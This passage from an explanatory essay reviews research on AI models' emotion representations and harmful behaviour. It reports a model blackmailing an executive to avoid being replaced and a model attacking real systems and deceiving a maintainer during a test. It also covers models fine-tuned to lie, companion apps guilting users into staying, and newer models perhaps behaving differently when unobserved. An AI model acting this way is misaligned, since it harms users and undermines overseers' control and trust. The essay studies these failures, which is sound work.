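The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, producing 56 versions. They trained the Machiavellian versions on only 36 questionnaire statements, each paired with the most Machiavellian answer, such as "I strongly agree". They trained other versions on narcissistic or psychopathic answers, a mixture of all three types, or the opposite answers.

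The effects extended well beyond the questionnaires. In moral dilemmas where even the consequences couldn't justify the harm, the original models endorsed it 22% of the time and the Machiavellian versions 54%. On the empathy questionnaire, the Machiavellian versions reported far more enjoyment of others' suffering, but their cognitive empathy was almost the same as the original models' (3.63 compared with 3.62). Cognitive empathy was slightly higher in the psychopathic versions (3.84) and clearly higher in the narcissistic ones (4.16).

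This fits better than Berg and Lulla's results with the view that understanding can serve any goal, but again the models were only describing themselves. One standard statement on the narcissism questionnaire is "I can read people like a book". Training a model to agree with statements like this could raise its score for cognitive empathy without making it better at reading people.

Lulla and colleagues also found that the dark versions lied more. In three rounds where lying was advantageous, the original models lied about 1.0 times on average and the narcissistic versions about 1.6 times. This conflicts with the finding that steering left deception unchanged, even though the two studies share an author and used similar games. The conflict may be partly because fine-tuning can alter much more of a model than strengthening three patterns does. The steered model's habit of always recommending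 the same option may explain the rest.

The 36 statements had a surprisingly large effect, given that none of them told the models to endorse harm in dilemmas. The most likely explanation is that the models had already learned from human writing what manipulative people are like, so a few answers were enough to indicate which sort of character to play in other situations. Training on the opposite answers lowered the models' scores for dark traits. Fine-tuning also taught the models to give very short answers, which made them poor at following other instructions. It is therefore hard to say how they would behave in a real conversation.

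### Emotion patterns inside Claude

Questionnaires don't show what happens inside a model when it reads about someone's feelings. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026). For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate", they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of each one. They also removed features that varied in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

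The patterns respond to what a passage means as well as to its words. In one test, a user says they have taken a painkiller, feel great, and want help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" pattern more active just before the model replied. The user wasn't frightened, so the model's activity resembled worry for Prinz's euphoric drug addict rather than a copy of her joy.

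In another test, users reported things like losing a job or ignoring chest pains, or complained that the model's last answer was useless. The "loving" pattern rose before every reply, whatever the user seemed to feel. The model was apparently preparing a caring answer, though this doesn't show that it cared. Sofroniew and colleagues say that such patterns influence a model's behavior but don't imply that it feels anything.

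The researchers also looked for patterns that distinguished different people's emotions. They found one set for the speaker's emotions and another for the listener's. The two sets were almost unrelated, so the pattern for a speaker's fear was very different from the pattern for a listener's. Neither set was specific to Claude. The speaker's set represented the user's fear during the user's turn and Claude's during Claude's, and it worked the same way for two invented characters.

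The findings partly support both sides of the argument between Millidge and Byrnes. The model reuses one set of patterns for every speaker, as Millidge would expect, but it also keeps track of whose state is whose, as Byrnes would expect. Millidge's account also requires an agent that already minds its own pain, but the researchers found no patterns reserved for Claude's own emotions, though they may have missed some.

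The model's emotion patterns were related to its preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and ranked 64 activities by its choices. "Help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583, formatting data scored 1,374, and being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465. Activities that triggered the "hostile" pattern tended to rank low, and strengthening that pattern while the model read about an activity lowered the activity's rank further.

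The same paper suggests that a good part of the model's reluctance to do harm came from later training, when it could already represent the emotions involved. Models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and are then trained further to act as helpful assistants. The model's emotion patterns and most of its preferences were similar after both stages. The main exception was harmful and unsafe tasks, which it consistently preferred less after the second stage.

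### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the patterns affect how the model treats people. In an invented scenario, the model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 tried to blackmail Kyle in 22% of runs. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the released version rarely does this.

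Steering changed the rate dramatically, even at modest strength.

| Pattern | Blackmail when strengthened | Blackmail when weakened |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

The effects of other emotions didn't depend simply on whether the emotion was kind or unkind. Strengthening "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. A little extra anger made it more common, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over Kyle. Weakening nervousness also led to more blackmail, and the model then wrote confident justifications with few of its usual moral reservations. This resembles Maibom's suggestion that psychopaths behave badly partly because they feel little fear. It also gives some support to the view that emotions other than empathy do much to restrain harmful behavior.

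None of this shows whether representing Kyle's feelings makes the model more or less willing to hurt him. The "desperate" pattern was active when the model read Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again when it planned to threaten him. Strengthening the pattern throughout the scenario could have affected how the model represented Kyle, Alex, or both. The model's written reasoning suggests that Alex's desperation mattered more, since it focused on Alex's imminent destruction and mentioned the affair as leverage.

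The researchers did not alter the representation of the feelings of the victim, Kyle, on its own. They found that a person's emotion becomes active again in the model when the text refers back to that person, so they might be able to strengthen Kyle's fear only at those points and leave everything about Alex unchanged. Understanding the victim would be restraining the model if blackmail became rarer, and helping the model exploit him if the threats became more frequent or better aimed.

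### Being told that the victim is real

Kyle doesn't exist, and a model that worked this out might reasonably treat blackmailing him as harmless. An accident in July 2026 involved real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer, though AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

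The institute then replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, with bad arguments, that its targets were only part of the test. In the simple model, this belief sets H to zero. An agent that thought its victim was imaginary would feel free to attack, however much weight it gave to real suffering.

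According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. This suggests that the model's not knowing this does not fully explain the attacks. The model also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

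The simplest interpretation is that the model knew about the harm and gave it too little weight. But it might not have believed what the researchers told it. In the replays the target really was simulated, so disbelief would have been correct, even if the model's reasons for it were bad. In July, however, the model had wrongly assumed that the target was simulated.

Alternatively, the model may recognise the harm when asked about it but not consider it while pursuing its task. Burghart and Mier discuss a similar idea about people with psychopathy, who may register a victim's distress only when it bears on their goal. Harm to a software maintainer is relevant to the model's task when it is answering a question about that harm, but not when it is trying to hack the software and the maintainer is just an obstacle. If so, a model could do very well on emotional intelligence tests, which always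 ask about feelings, and still ignore feelings in its work.

The incident is stronger evidence about understanding harm than about understanding emotions, because knowing that an attack would hurt someone requires much less understanding than knowing how they would feel. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But these models more often said they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

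### Companion apps that don't want users to leave

Millions of people talk to language models about their feelings, some of them through companion apps in which a model plays a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six such apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

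In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, some of these replies made people engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. They stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, so a company that used them might lose customers in the long run.

Dark empaths also use guilt to get their way, but an app can do this with very little understanding of its users. Most people feel awkward about leaving someone who seems hurt, so the same reproachful message will work on many users. A model that remembered what each user felt guilty about could use guilt much more effectively, but the study doesn't show that the apps did this.

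It also doesn't show what caused the manipulation. A company might have asked for clingy characters, its training might have rewarded longer conversations, or the models might have imitated clingy partners in fiction. One of the six apps, Flourish, which aims to improve users' wellbeing, used none of these tactics. So a machine can talk about feelings without using them, and its makers' goals for the conversation probably matter a good deal.

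Making companions warmer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a message from someone who was scared to paint because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. Normally, the model explained why people notice such coincidences, suggested a way to test the belief, and advised talking to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers strengthened the model's "loving" pattern, it called the paintings a gift and recommended painting sunrises. When they weakened the pattern, it rejected the belief more bluntly. The affectionate reply may have been the most pleasant to read, but it did nothing to correct the belief that frightened the person.

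### Whether care comes with the training text

The evidence so far may make language models look worse than they are, because in most of these studies researchers or companies had pushed a model towards bad behaviour or put it under unusual pressure. Without any steering, Llama-3.3-70B gave the highest possible ratings on questions about wanting to help others and made decent choices in nearly all the everyday situations. A model that was indifferent to others by default would not obviously answer and choose this way.

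A language model might plausibly acquire something like care as it learns to understand people. It learns about distress from letters, novels and advice columns, in which someone who describes a friend's grief usually goes on to comfort the friend. To predict the next sentence, the model has to learn how decent people respond as well as what the friend feels. It picks up these responses before it is given any task, unlike Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which has no reason to pick them up.

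A language model learns from the same books how a nurse would respond to a widow and how a trickster would. Anthropic's summary compares a model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well. A model that can play both roles understands the widow equally well in either one. Her protection depends on the model continuing to play the nurse, and Lulla and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen questionnaire answers can change which role it plays.

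Developers try to set the role a model plays by training it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after this training, using a message from a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened, and who hoped it wouldn't tell them to spend less time with it. The patterns for "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active before and after training.

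The earlier version's reply expressed concern about the user's isolation, but it also expressed honour at their trust and offered to help them feel understood by others while keeping up their "special connection". The later version's reply expressed worry plainly and described the loss of family and friends as a warning sign. Both versions recognised the user's loneliness, but only the earlier one offered to preserve the attachment that was making the loneliness worse.
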